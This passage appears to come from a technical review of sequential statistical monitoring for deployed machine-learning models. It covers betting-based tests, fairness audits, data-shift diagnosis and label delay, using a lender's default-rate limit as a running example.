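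Timans and colleagues therefore adjust the stake as losses arrive. With μ for the average loss so far and σ² for its variance, their stake is

λ = (μ − ε) / (σ² + (μ − ε)²),

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1/(2ε). It is a cautious approximation to the best stake. Even with perfect knowledge of μ and σ², it would take about 22 cases to detect an error rate of 30% and 205 to detect 15%.

### Confidence sequences and risk at release

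Podkopaev and Ramdas use estimation. They compute a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value no matter how often one checks.

The monitor can build such a sequence from bets. For each possible value m of the risk, a separate imaginary bettor bets that the true risk is above m. When her wealth reaches 1/δ, the monitor rules out m. The lower bound on the risk is the smallest value not yet ruled out.

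Their monitor compares this lower bound with performance at release. It first computes an upper bound on the risk at release from a labelled test sample. As new labels arrive, it updates a lower confidence sequence for the risk in deployment. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on current risk > upper bound on risk at release + tolerance.

Each bound gets half the error allowance, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. If the data keep changing, the lower bound applies to the running risk and needs a different formula, because the simple betting bound requires a constant average.

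Using two bounds creates a range of violations that the monitor will probably never detect. The lender's upper bound at release is about 9.7%, so with a tolerance of 2 points, the alarm requires a lower bound above 11.7%. Suppose the true risk was 8% at release and is now 11%, which exceeds the intended limit of 10%. More data from deployment won't help, because the lower bound converges to 11%. A larger sample at release would help. With 10,000 loans and the same default rate, the alarm level falls to about 10.5%. The method also allows a fixed limit, which avoids the problem.

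Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the monitor on a network trained to read handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They fed the network batches of 50 digits, either clean or with one of several distortions, and repeated each test 50 times. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently triggered alarms, although this is arguably the mildest distortion to a human reader. In a second experiment, a system returned a list of candidate labels for each photograph, and the monitor checked how often the list omitted the correct label. Only the densest of three levels of fog consistently increased these omissions enough to trigger an alarm.

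The monitor thus raised no alarm over visible changes that did little damage. But the images were distorted from the first case, so these experiments don't show how long the monitor would take to raise an alarm if the distortion began after months of good performance. In a separate simulation of gradual change, one class of cases grew from 25% to 85% of the data in steps of 10 points every 200 cases, and the monitor consistently detected the increase in running risk.

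### Experiments with changing image streams

Timans and colleagues compared the wealth process with a simple running average, which raises an alarm as soon as the average loss passes the limit. In their first experiment, a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles had to flag images of anything else. The researchers mixed in photographs of house numbers, increasing their share by 5 percentage points every 200 cases. The classifier made an error when it flagged an animal or vehicle, or failed to flag a house number.

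The second experiment used satellite images of buildings and land use. A classifier trained on images from 2002 to 2012 returned a list of possible labels for each image from 2013 to 2017. A list that lacked the right label counted as an error. The shift came from real changes over the years. Both experiments set ε = δ = 10% and ran 50 times for many decision thresholds, such as how unusual an image must look before the system flags it.

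| Stream and cases used | Mean delay, running average | Thresholds with more than 10% false alarms, running average | Mean delay, wealth process | Thresholds with more than 10% false alarms, wealth process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, all cases | 408 | 4% | 563 | 0% |
| Photographs, last 50 | 77 | 71% | 349 | 0% |
| Satellite, all cases | 166 | 2% | 262 | 0% |
| Satellite, last 50 | 101 | 6% | 239 | 0% |

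The running average was faster but unreliable, especially over short windows. Part of its apparent speed comes from alarms raised before the violation, which count as negative delays and lower the mean delay. Because it made no allowance for chance, it was easy to beat on false alarms but hard to beat on speed.

The wealth process raised no false alarms at any threshold in any of the runs, although the guarantee allows them in up to 10% of runs. This suggests that it was more conservative than necessary. It was still the fastest of the methods with a guarantee. On the photographs, using all cases, a version that adds up evidence instead of multiplying it took 694 cases on average to raise an alarm, and one that subtracts a penalty for the variance of the losses took 807.

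Larger batches help all the methods. With 50 labelled photographs per step and a window of 50 steps, the wealth process needed 131 steps instead of 349, but it used about 6,500 labels instead of 349.

### Betting on a gap between two groups

A sceptic can also bet that a system treats two groups differently. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test in which she sees one prediction or decision from each group at a time. If Y_A and Y_B are 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, each pair multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B). When the approval rates are equal, the difference averages zero and she can expect no profit. The same formula tests equal opportunity if the monitor includes only applicants who would repay.

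The lender's rule permits a gap of up to 10 points, so the test must look for a gap larger than that. The sceptic splits her money in half and plays two games. One multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B − 0.1) and the other by 1 + λ(Y_B − Y_A − 0.1), where λ is her stake. She raises an alarm if either half grows by a factor of 2/δ. The stakes must not be negative, or she would profit from a gap within the limit. The paper's stated range includes negative stakes, but its guarantee holds only without them.

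The expected delay before detection is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the excess over the permitted gap. If the lender's approval rates move to 57% and 43%, the gap is 14 points, which is 4 more than permitted. With δ = 5% and the best stake, detection then takes about 2,300 pairs of applicants, or more than two months. If the rates move to 60% and 40%, the excess is 10 points, and detection takes about 360 pairs, or 11 days of applications.

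Chugg and colleagues compared their basic betting test with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the one observed. They used credit default and US census data, with models that violated equal opportunity. In the credit data, the gap was only about 3 percentage points. Without correction for repeated testing, the permutation tests sometimes found the violation sooner than the betting test, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. Halving the error allowance with each repeat usually made them slower than the betting test.

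Even the corrected permutation test raised too many false alarms in an experiment where a fair model was replaced by an unfair one after 400 steps. A permutation test assumes that the order of the cases doesn't matter, and a changing population breaks that assumption. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit. But it is guaranteed to eventually detect a gap only if the gap persists, so it may miss a temporary one.

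Chugg and colleagues add a final step for audits that run out of budget before raising an alarm. The auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects fairness if the wealth is at least U/δ. With δ = 10% and a final wealth of 8, the auditor rejects fairness 80% of the time, and the overall chance of a false alarm stays within 10%. The auditor can do this only once and cannot resume the test afterwards.

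### Watching many constraints at once

A lender that monitors default rates in ten regions, with δ = 5% for each, has up to a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the error allowance by the number of constraints, k, so each wealth process must reach k/δ, which for ten regions raises the threshold from 20 to 200. Detection takes about 77% longer, because ln 200 is 1.77 times ln 20.

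*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies ways to pool the evidence. Raising an alarm when the average of the ten wealths reaches 20 works about as well as Bonferroni if only one region has a problem, because a single wealth of 200 brings the average to 20 even if the other nine are zero.

Multiplying the wealths works better than averaging them when many regions each have a small problem. If each of the ten has reached only 1.35, the product is already 20. But the product can miss a serious problem in one region. If one region has a wealth of 200 and the other nine have 0.5, the product is only 0.4. The researchers propose a balanced test, whose wealth is half the average plus half the product. It reaches the threshold by the time either the average or the product reaches twice the threshold, which is a small increase on a logarithmic scale.

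The simulations used 250 data streams. When only a few streams had a problem, the product had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps, while the balanced test was nearly as fast as Bonferroni. When 75% of the streams had a problem, the product and the balanced test both raised an alarm within about 50 steps, faster than the other methods.

The researchers also audited ConceptCLIP, a model that classifies medical images, on ten combinations of scan type and body part. Its predictions were off by at least 5 percentage points on average in eight of the ten, and the product and balanced tests raised an alarm first. After the researchers corrected the predictions for every combination except colon endoscopy, Bonferroni and the average were fastest, followed closely by the balanced test.

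Pooling has two drawbacks for the lender. An alarm from the pooled wealth shows that at least one constraint is violated but not which one, whereas a Bonferroni alarm identifies a particular constraint. Multiplying the wealth across streams also requires the streams to be independent. The lender's regions might share an economic shock, and its default rate and approval gap depend on the same applicants. Averaging remains valid when streams are dependent, but multiplying may count the same chance fluctuation several times.

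### When a long good record delays the alarm

The detection times so far assume that the violation starts when monitoring does. Usually a system works well for a while first, and the sceptic loses money during that time. Timans and colleagues give a worst-case detection delay that grows in proportion to the length of this initial period.

In the earlier example, a system's error rate jumps from 5% to 20%, with ε = δ = 10%. If the violation came at the start, a sceptic using the best fixed stake for 20% would detect it in about 52 cases. But after 900 good cases, she has lost so much that she needs about 1,600 cases to recover and raise the alarm.

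The adjustable stake of Timans and colleagues avoids most of these losses because it is zero whenever the average loss is below the limit. But the sceptic then starts betting too late, typically staking nothing until the running average reaches 10%, which again takes 450 further cases. Chugg and colleagues state that drift slows their test by at most a constant factor. Their bound applies that factor to the good period too, so it still permits a delay proportional to the length of that period.

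One remedy is to average over only the most recent cases. With a window of 200 cases, the average passes 10% about 67 cases after the change, and betting starts then. Timans and colleagues tested windows on data from a ship's gas turbine, where the model's predictions became worse as the compressor wore out. A window of 50 readings cut the mean delay from 1,416 readings to 394. Very short windows make the stake erratic, and on the photographs a window of 10 led to a longer delay than a window of 50.

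The guarantee holds if the window affects only the stake, because the stake still depends only on past losses. It doesn't hold if the monitor also drops old losses when it calculates the wealth. That would erase the sceptic's past losing bets, and chance alone would eventually cause a false alarm in some window. The experiments produced no false alarms, which is reassuring for streams of similar length but doesn't guarantee the same for a system that runs for years.

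Another approach is to restart the betting. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the initial unit of money among an endless series of bettors, one starting at each case. Bettors keep their shares in cash until they start, so one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. Since the shares add up to one unit, Ville's inequality still applies to the total. However, later bettors start with very little. Under the paper's division, the bettor who starts at case 901 has about 0.000017 units and must multiply it by about 600,000 to raise an alarm.

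Alternatively, each new bettor can receive a fresh unit. *E-detectors* (2022) develops this approach. The monitor adds up the wealth of all the bettors, or follows a single bettor and resets when its wealth falls too low. The delay no longer depends on the length of the good record. But because new money keeps entering, a false alarm will generally come eventually. The method guarantees only that the average run length, the expected number of cases until a false alarm, is at least the alarm threshold. A lender that makes 12,000 loans a year and wants an average of at least ten years between false alarms needs a threshold of 120,000.

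The table compares approximate delays for the jump from 5% to 20%, assuming every bettor uses the best stake for 20%.

| Good cases before the change | One bettor, fixed stake | Restarts sharing one unit | Restarts with fresh units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 74 | 263 |
| 900 | 1,600 | 300 | 263 |
| 9,000 | 15,700 | 365 | 263 |
| Guarantee | At most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm | The same | At least 120,000 cases on average before a false alarm |

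With shared money, the delay grows with the logarithm of the good period. Liu and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even one that knows exactly what the data look like before and after the change. With fresh money, the delay of 263 cases is ln 120,000 divided by D. Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that, for averages of bounded losses, this form of delay is the best possible as the required run length becomes large.

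An average run length is a weak guarantee, though. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that it limits only the mean and allows false alarms to cluster early. A monitor that raised a false alarm on the first day half the time, and otherwise ran for twenty years without one, would also average about ten years. A limit on the average suits an engineer who can easily investigate an alarm and carry on. A regulator who might fine the lender has more reason to require a limit on the chance of any false alarm.

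Liu and colleagues tested shared restarts on a related problem, detecting a change in a model's inputs without labels. After 8,000 clean photographs, they switched to badly corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, their method had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier betting method that adjusts its stake gradually. In a simulation, the earlier method's delay rose from 24 cases when the change came immediately to 216 when it came after 4,000 normal cases. The theory behind the new method covers a single jump to a stable new state, but the method also did well in simulations of gradual drift.

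Replacing the model also restarts the monitoring. If the lender retrains every year and gives each new model its own wealth process with δ = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years can reach 40%. To keep that chance at 5% over the decade, the lender could give each model a δ of 0.5%, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 200.

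## Which changes in the data break a constraint

Some monitors raise an alarm whenever the data change, even if every constraint is still met. A shift is harmful only if it pushes a monitored quantity beyond its limit, so the same shift can break one constraint but not another. Even a small shift can do damage if it is concentrated in a single group, while a much larger one can be harmless.

### Large harmless shifts and small harmful ones

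Suppose the lender releases a phone app, and the share of borrowers who apply by phone rises from 20% to 70%. Borrowers with the same credit history default at the same rate however they apply, and 30% still have a short history, so the default rate stays at 8%. Credit analysts often measure such changes with the population stability index (PSI), which adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

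over all categories. Here it is 1.12, far above the 0.25 that analysts conventionally treat as a large shift.

Suppose instead that one large employer stops issuing standard payslips. Each month, the lender now refuses 40 applicants it would previously have approved, all in group B, because it cannot confirm their income. Approvals in group B fall from 460 to 420 in 1,000, and the gap between the groups widens from 8 to 12 percentage points, which breaks the 10-point limit. But the share of all applicants without a confirmed income rises only from 5% to 7%, a PSI of less than 0.01. If those 40 people would have defaulted at the average rate, the default rate doesn't change.

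*CredWise* (2026) reports that, in real credit data, the PSI for revolving utilisation (the share of available credit that borrowers were using) had reached 0.33 by 2018. The paper notes that this shift alone doesn't prove the model got worse.

Under covariate shift, the harm depends on which cases become more common. The lender's borrowers with long credit histories default at 5% and those with short histories at 15%, so each percentage point increase in the share with short histories adds 0.1 points to the overall default rate. The rate reaches the 10% limit when half the borrowers have short histories. The student campaign raised their share to 60%, which put the rate above the limit. An increase from 30% to 45% would also have been an obvious shift, but the rate would have stayed below the limit.

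Concept shift can leave the inputs exactly as they were, as when rents rose, so no test of the inputs alone can detect it.

### When one outcome becomes rarer

Prior shift can make a model look worse by lowering its precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive. This can happen even when the model treats each class as before, with the same recall (the share of positive cases it flags) and specificity (the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged).

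Take a fraud detector with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If 100 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, it flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 honest payments, so its precision is 80/170, or 47%. If only 20 payments are fraudulent, it flags 16 of them and 98 of the 980 honest ones, and precision falls to 16/114, or 14%. In general, with π for the share of positive cases,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)).

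The F1 score falls too, from 0.59 to 0.24, while the share of correct decisions rises from 89% to 89.8%. A bank that requires at least a third of its flagged payments to be fraudulent now violates that constraint. It could raise the detector's threshold to flag fewer payments, but it would then miss more fraud.

In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) monitor recall and specificity because each is a rate within one class, so the size of that class cancels out.

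This works only if the averages are computed carefully. An ordinary running average of recall gives more weight to periods when positive cases were common. In the paper's example, recall drops from 75% to 50% just as the positive class becomes four times rarer, and an average over recent time steps is still 62.5%. Prati and de Faria instead update recall only when a positive case arrives, and specificity only when a negative one does. For each estimate, their detector squares the difference from its value in a reference period and divides by the variance. It raises an alarm when the sum of the two results passes a threshold. They set that threshold by simulation so that 5% of stable runs ever produce an alarm. The usual threshold for a single test would have produced false alarms in 8% to 68% of stable runs.

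The experiments compared how often each detector raised an alarm under a pure prior shift and under no shift. The simulated streams covered 144 combinations of settings. The real streams came from data on electricity prices, flight delays, network attacks and forest cover. They used a fixed classifier and resampled cases to create a pure prior shift. The table shows the extra false alarms under prior shift, in percentage points.

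| What the detector watches | Simulated streams | Electricity, flights and network | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and specificity, averaged by class | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| Recall and specificity, averaged over time | +6.4 | +7.2 | +11.5 |
| A weighted sum of the two, averaged over time | +5.5 | +5.4 | +2.4 |

A widely used detector that monitors a model's error rate had no extra false alarms when the model's recall and specificity were equal. When recall was 90% and specificity was 70%, the detector's false alarm rate was up to 70 percentage points higher. A model with that recall and specificity misclassifies 10% of positives and 30% of negatives, so its error rate rises from 20% to 28% if positives fall from half of all cases to a tenth.

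The class-based detector found a 20-point drop in specificity in 86% of simulated runs, but the same drop in recall in only 53%. Recall is hard to monitor when positives are rare. In runs of 1,000 cases, the chance of detecting the drop in recall was 19% with about 25 positives after the change and 85% with about 250.

With more than two classes, prior shift can change even specificity, because the "negative" cases come from several classes whose proportions may change. Prati and de Faria solve this by tracking how often the model assigns cases from each true class to each of the other classes.

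The clean results depended on the resampling. When the researchers ran the electricity and flight data in their original order, the detectors raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs with no added shift, because the inputs typical of each class were also changing. Higher thresholds removed these alarms, but the detectors could then hardly detect a model the researchers had deliberately damaged.

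The lender also wants to know something that recall and specificity don't measure. The table below shows the lender's three shifts again, with a short credit history as a warning flag for default.

| Situation | Default rate | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 8% | 56% | 72% | 15% |
| Prior shift (downturn) | 12% | 56% | 72% | 22% |
| Covariate shift (students) | 11% | 82% | 43% | 15% |
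| Concept shift (rents) | 11% | 68% | 75% | 25% |

In the downturn, recall and specificity stay the same while the default rate exceeds its limit, so a monitor that tracks only those two measures would miss the violation. Recall and specificity change most when the students arrive, even though each type of borrower is as risky as before. The lender can use the two measures to help explain why defaults rose, but still has to monitor the default rate itself.

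### How WATCH separates mild shifts from severe ones

Covariate shift needs a different correction. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor that adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm when it cannot adapt. The monitor builds on conformal prediction, which turns a model's prediction into a range meant to contain the true value a chosen share of the time, such as 90%, called the coverage.

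The monitor scores each case by how far the prediction was from the true outcome. It then compares each new score with the scores of earlier labelled cases, called the calibration set. The conformal p-value is the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If new cases resemble the old ones, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

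A bettor gambles that the p-values won't be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each p-value p multiplies her wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where she chooses ε to be −1, 0 or 1. If she expects low p-values, she chooses −1, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies her wealth by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The monitor raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 1/δ, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms as before.

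As described so far, the bettor can also profit from a harmless change. Suppose 2% of the lender's long-history loans and 20% of its short-history loans score above a certain value. Together these are 7.4% of all loans at release and 12.8% after the student campaign, even though each type of loan is as predictable as before. P-values of 7.4% or less now occur 12.8% of the time, so the bettor makes money.

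WATCH removes this advantage by weighting the calibration cases to match the new mix. Short-history borrowers have gone from 30% to 60% of borrowers, so each of their old loans gets a weight of 60/30, or 2, and each old long-history loan gets 40/70, or about 0.57. The borderline p-value becomes 12.8%, which is how often such loans now occur. In practice nobody knows the true ratios, so WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, calculates the weights from its probabilities, and updates the weights as cases arrive.

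A second bettor, who sees only the inputs, determines when the weighting starts. All calibration cases count equally until her wealth passes a set threshold. Comparing the two bettors then gives a diagnosis:

| Bettor on inputs | Main bettor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Severe covariate shift |
| No change | Alarm | Concept shift |

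Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening condition, from a patient's age. A shift in the patient population towards young adults, who are common in the training data, is mild. If the new patients are much older than those in the training data, the shift is severe, because there are too few similar past cases to reweight. A new microbe that is especially dangerous to children causes a concept shift.

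The diagnosis can be wrong when shifts coincide. A concept shift that comes with a change in inputs looks like a severe covariate shift. The lender's downturn is a prior shift, but it would probably look like a concept shift because it barely changes the mix of borrowers.

In one experiment with US medical spending data, the researchers made the patients younger and better educated after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The prediction ranges still contained at least 90% of true values. WATCH adapted, narrowed its ranges and raised no alarm, while the unweighted version raised one. On small photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when more than half the images were clean and the rest were slightly brightened, but it did when 70% had the strongest distortion. Across many kinds of mild distortion, it raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the unweighted version, though it missed slightly more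 changes.

The team also simulated concept shifts by altering the true outcomes in three datasets and compared WATCH with the betting test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Both methods had a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Data | Mean delay, WATCH | Mean delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle hire | 190 cases | 603 cases |
| Superconductors | 173 cases | 803 cases |

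The unweighted version was just as fast, so the speed comes from betting on p-values rather than the weights. The comparison also favours WATCH because it responds to any change in the scores, while the other test responds only to evidence that the ranges miss too many true values.

WATCH can therefore raise an alarm when no limit is broken. In a test on artificial data, a simple classifier failed to learn the right weights, and WATCH raised an alarm although coverage had gone up. With a more flexible classifier, it raised no alarm. The false alarm guarantee also needs more than the basic theory provides, because once the weighting starts, every p-value uses the same calibration cases, so the p-values are not independent. Prinster and colleagues say the guarantee holds if each new case gets a fresh calibration set, or if the shared set is large enough to represent the true distribution of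 scores.

The lender's more basic difficulty is that every score requires a true outcome, which can take up to a year to arrive.

### Simulated shifts after a fairness correction

A developer who finds an unfair gap between groups before release can correct it by setting a separate cut-off for each group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested this correction in eight evaluations, in domains including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The evaluations used seven independent data sources and covered 21 combinations of model and domain.

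The correction, when used to equalise the rates of positive predictions, narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations where it had been above 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 where it had been below 5 points. Some of the failures came from tiny groups, because the measure compares the most and least favoured groups however small they are. The criminal justice test data had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 test records, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14.

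Narla then simulated the correction wearing off by moving each gap linearly 60% of the way back to its original size. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) monitor added up the amount by which the gap exceeded 11 points (a 10-point limit plus one point of slack) and raised an alarm when the total passed 10 points. For example, a gap of 19.3 points adds 8.3 points at each step and triggers an alarm on the second step.

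The monitor flagged nine of the 21 combinations within two steps of deployment. Their gaps were above the limit from the start, so shift did not cause these violations. The monitor flagged five more combinations seven or eight steps into the simulated shift. All five used the same law school data, so they are weaker evidence than five combinations from separate domains would be.

The remaining seven never triggered an alarm. Six of them never passed the 10-point limit. The seventh, a model of student performance, peaked near 13 points, but the excess did not build up enough before the simulation ended. The monitor missed this small violation because it allows some slack.

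Narla set the size of each shift in advance, so arithmetic determines much of the result. If a correction reduces a gap from 35 points to 3 and 60% of that reduction is later lost, the gap grows back to about 22 points, and the monitor is bound to respond eventually. The simulation shows how long the monitor takes to respond to a shift of known size, but it can't show how often or how quickly real corrections wear off.

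The same limitation affects *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), which tracked racial gaps in a credit model by test year. The difference in approval rates varied between about 1 and 3 percentage points, and the equal opportunity gap varied between about 1 and 8. The largest changes came in 2020 and 2021, but a simulated recession caused them.

Simulation is still the best way to measure false alarms, because the researcher knows whether a violation has occurred. Prati and de Faria could count false alarms under prior shift only because they had created the shift themselves.

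### Long-term records from hospitals and lenders

Researchers have also run models on many years of past records to see how real changes affect the models. Some changes were easy to detect but caused no measured harm. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test on the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave after some delay, but the model's AUC, averaged over 14 conditions, barely changed.

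That average may have hidden some harm. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions changed more. The test's sensitivity also varied in ways they couldn't explain. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but didn't detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%.

The longest record of fairness comes from Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They trained models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023 on nearly 1.6 million further operations. The models were not in clinical use. They also tested a second version of each model, which they updated whenever its calibration got worse for the patient population as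 a whole.

In all three original models, accuracy and calibration declined and the accuracy gap between women and men widened. Updating the models brought the gap back to roughly its initial size for readmission, reduced it for death and had no effect on it for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups without closing the gap.

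The gap in the pneumonia model's calibration between men and women narrowed because calibration got worse for men. It stayed stable for women, for whom it had been slightly worse at the start. Updating the model helped men more and stopped the gap from narrowing. A lender that monitors only the gap between groups could likewise mistake a decline in the better-served group for progress.

The readmission model's recall rose over the decade while its accuracy fell. This resembles the student example, where more people belong to the type that the model flags. Kidney failure, for instance, affected 11.5% of patients in 2013 and 14.6% in the years after. Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and don't establish a cause. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%.

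Whether a lender notices a violation can depend on which measure it monitors. In the LendingClub study by Shoeibi and colleagues, a lender that watched only the AUC would have missed the rise in recorded defaults between the 2013 and 2016 loans. The team also trained models on one segment of borrowers and tested them on another. Models trained on the new segment had AUCs within 0.01 of theirs, so there was again no sign of a large concept shift, though the new segments were smaller and gave those models less data to learn from.

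Changes in how people work can matter as much as changes in the population. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020 to study a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Staff at one hospital began to run fewer BNP blood tests, which help diagnose heart failure, and fewer D-dimer blood tests, which help rule out blood clots. The model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. It also fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, alongside the drop in BNP testing, and by 0.11 for cancer patients, alongside the drop in D-dimer testing.

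The monitor found no shift in the data when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, even though this change might have seemed more worrying.

The losses for individual patient groups are less certain than the reported margins of error suggest, because those margins reflect differences between five training runs of the model, not chance in which patients fell into each group. The study also doesn't explain why staff ran fewer tests. They can't have been reacting to this model, because the researchers ran it only on past records. In a live deployment, however, the system itself can cause such a change.

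## What can be concluded while labels are late

The detection times given so far leave out the blind period, which is the time between a decision and the arrival of its label. During that time nobody can check whether the decision was right.

The length of the label delay varies widely. In card fraud, investigators soon check a small number of alerts, but most labels arrive several days later, once customers have had time to report payments they didn't make (Dal Pozzolo, 2015). *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that cardholders must first notice the misuse and then file a dispute with their bank. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) at Mastercard put the delay at one to six months in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*. *Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) reports a delay of several weeks or even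 months for customers who fail to pay for online services. In medicine, a model that predicts death within 30 days gets no label for a survivor until the 30 days are over, and Solozobov (2026) mentions clinical labels that arrive months or years late in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. Some labels never arrive, which *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) treats as a separate case from a finite delay.

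### How long an alarm takes

If a monitor uses only complete labels, the time from the start of a violation to the alarm is

label delay + time to gather enough cases.

If the lender waits twelve months for each loan's label, its earlier detection times become:

| True default rate (limit 10%) | Loans needed | Time to make them | Time to the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67 | 2 days | 12 months and 2 days |
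| 12% | 1,400 | 6 weeks | 13.5 months |
| 11% | 5,500 | 5.5 months | 17.5 months |

At a default rate of 12%, the lender makes about 13,400 loans before the alarm, and about 270 more of them default than the limit allows. A statistical test that needed half as many loans would bring the alarm forward by only three weeks, whereas getting the labels at month six would bring it forward by six months.

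The delay also increases the number of cases a monitor has to keep. To compute recall, it needs at least one labelled positive case. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a window of about 3,000 payments contains a fraud 95% of the time. Prati and de Faria show that the window must grow by the number of cases that arrive during the delay, so a bank that handles 10,000 payments a day and waits 30 days for labels needs a window of about 303,000 payments.

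In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated how label delay affects an alarm. They trained a classifier on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental health condition. They then generated artificial respondents for whom the link between treatment and trouble at work weakened over 20 steps. Each step had 500 cases, which would take 1.7 days to arrive at 300 cases a day. The detector raised an alarm when precision fell more than 5 percentage points below its starting value.

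With instant labels, the alarm came at step 6. With a one-week delay (four steps), it came at step 10. With delays of a month and a year, no alarm came within the simulation's 20 steps. A month is 18 steps, so with that delay the alarm would have come at step 24 if the simulation had run longer.

The simulation also shows how late labels can mislead an operator. Precision was 10 points below its starting value at step 6 but only 3 to 4 points below it at steps 7 to 9, probably by chance, since each step had only about 270 flagged cases. An operator with week-old labels would have seen an alarm at step 10 and then reassuring results at steps 11 to 13, when precision was actually 11 to 14 points below its starting value.

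Defaults show up before repayments, so the lender could score every loan at month six, counting it as a loss if it has defaulted and as a success otherwise. This can only understate the losses, so the betting test keeps its limit on false alarms. Suppose 30% of loans eventually default, half of them by month six. The six-month default rate is then 15%, which the lender can detect with about 245 loans, so the alarm comes after six months and a week instead of a year. But if 12% eventually default, only 6% will have defaulted by month six, and this test will almost certainly not raise an alarm.

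The lender could catch smaller violations by lowering the month-six limit to 5%, because half of all defaults normally appear by then. This works only if the timing of defaults stays the same.

### One record, two default rates

Suppose that of 1,000 approved loans, 60 have defaulted by month six. The other 940 are pending, because the lender can't confirm a repayment before month twelve. The estimated default rate depends entirely on how the lender treats them:

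| Treatment of the 940 pending loans | Estimated default rate | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as good | 6% | Met |
| Leave them out | 100% | Violated |
| Assume that half of all defaults have shown | 12% | Violated |
| Assume that three quarters of all defaults have shown | 8% | Met |

The first two estimates are plainly wrong. Some pending loans will still default, and leaving them out removes every loan that could turn out well. The last two both use the formula

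default rate = defaults so far / (loans × share of defaults that show by now).

Normally, half of the eventual defaults would have appeared by now, so the observed rate of 6% would imply a true rate of 12%. But a downturn may have brought defaults forward, so that people who would have missed a payment in month nine missed one in month four. If three quarters of the defaults have already appeared, the true rate is 8%. The true rate is within the 10% limit only if at least 60% of the defaults have appeared.

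More loans of the same age would not show which explanation is right, because both would fit 6,000 defaults among 100,000 loans just as well. This is identification uncertainty, and it adds to sampling uncertainty. Even if the lender knew that the share was exactly half, 60 defaults in 1,000 loans would be compatible with final default rates from about 9% to 15%.

By month nine, the lender should see about 90 defaults if they normally arrive at a steady pace, or about 70 if the downturn brought them forward and only 20 remain. That difference is large enough to favour one explanation well before month twelve.

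Solozobov calls this kind of estimate outcome-maturity modelling and warns that it fails when the reporting pattern changes or when early labels are not typical of the rest. The lender can't easily check the pattern, because its newest complete record of when defaults arrive comes from loans it made a year ago. If the downturn began last month, that record reflects earlier economic conditions.

### When delay biases an estimate

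If the delay is unrelated to the outcome, the system's decision or the group being measured, late labels make an estimate out of date but otherwise sound, because the labelled cases are a fair sample of older cases. Prati and de Faria simulated an average delay of 25 steps, using an estimate that mostly reflected the last 100 steps. Recall computed from the available labels was off by less than 1 percentage point on average.

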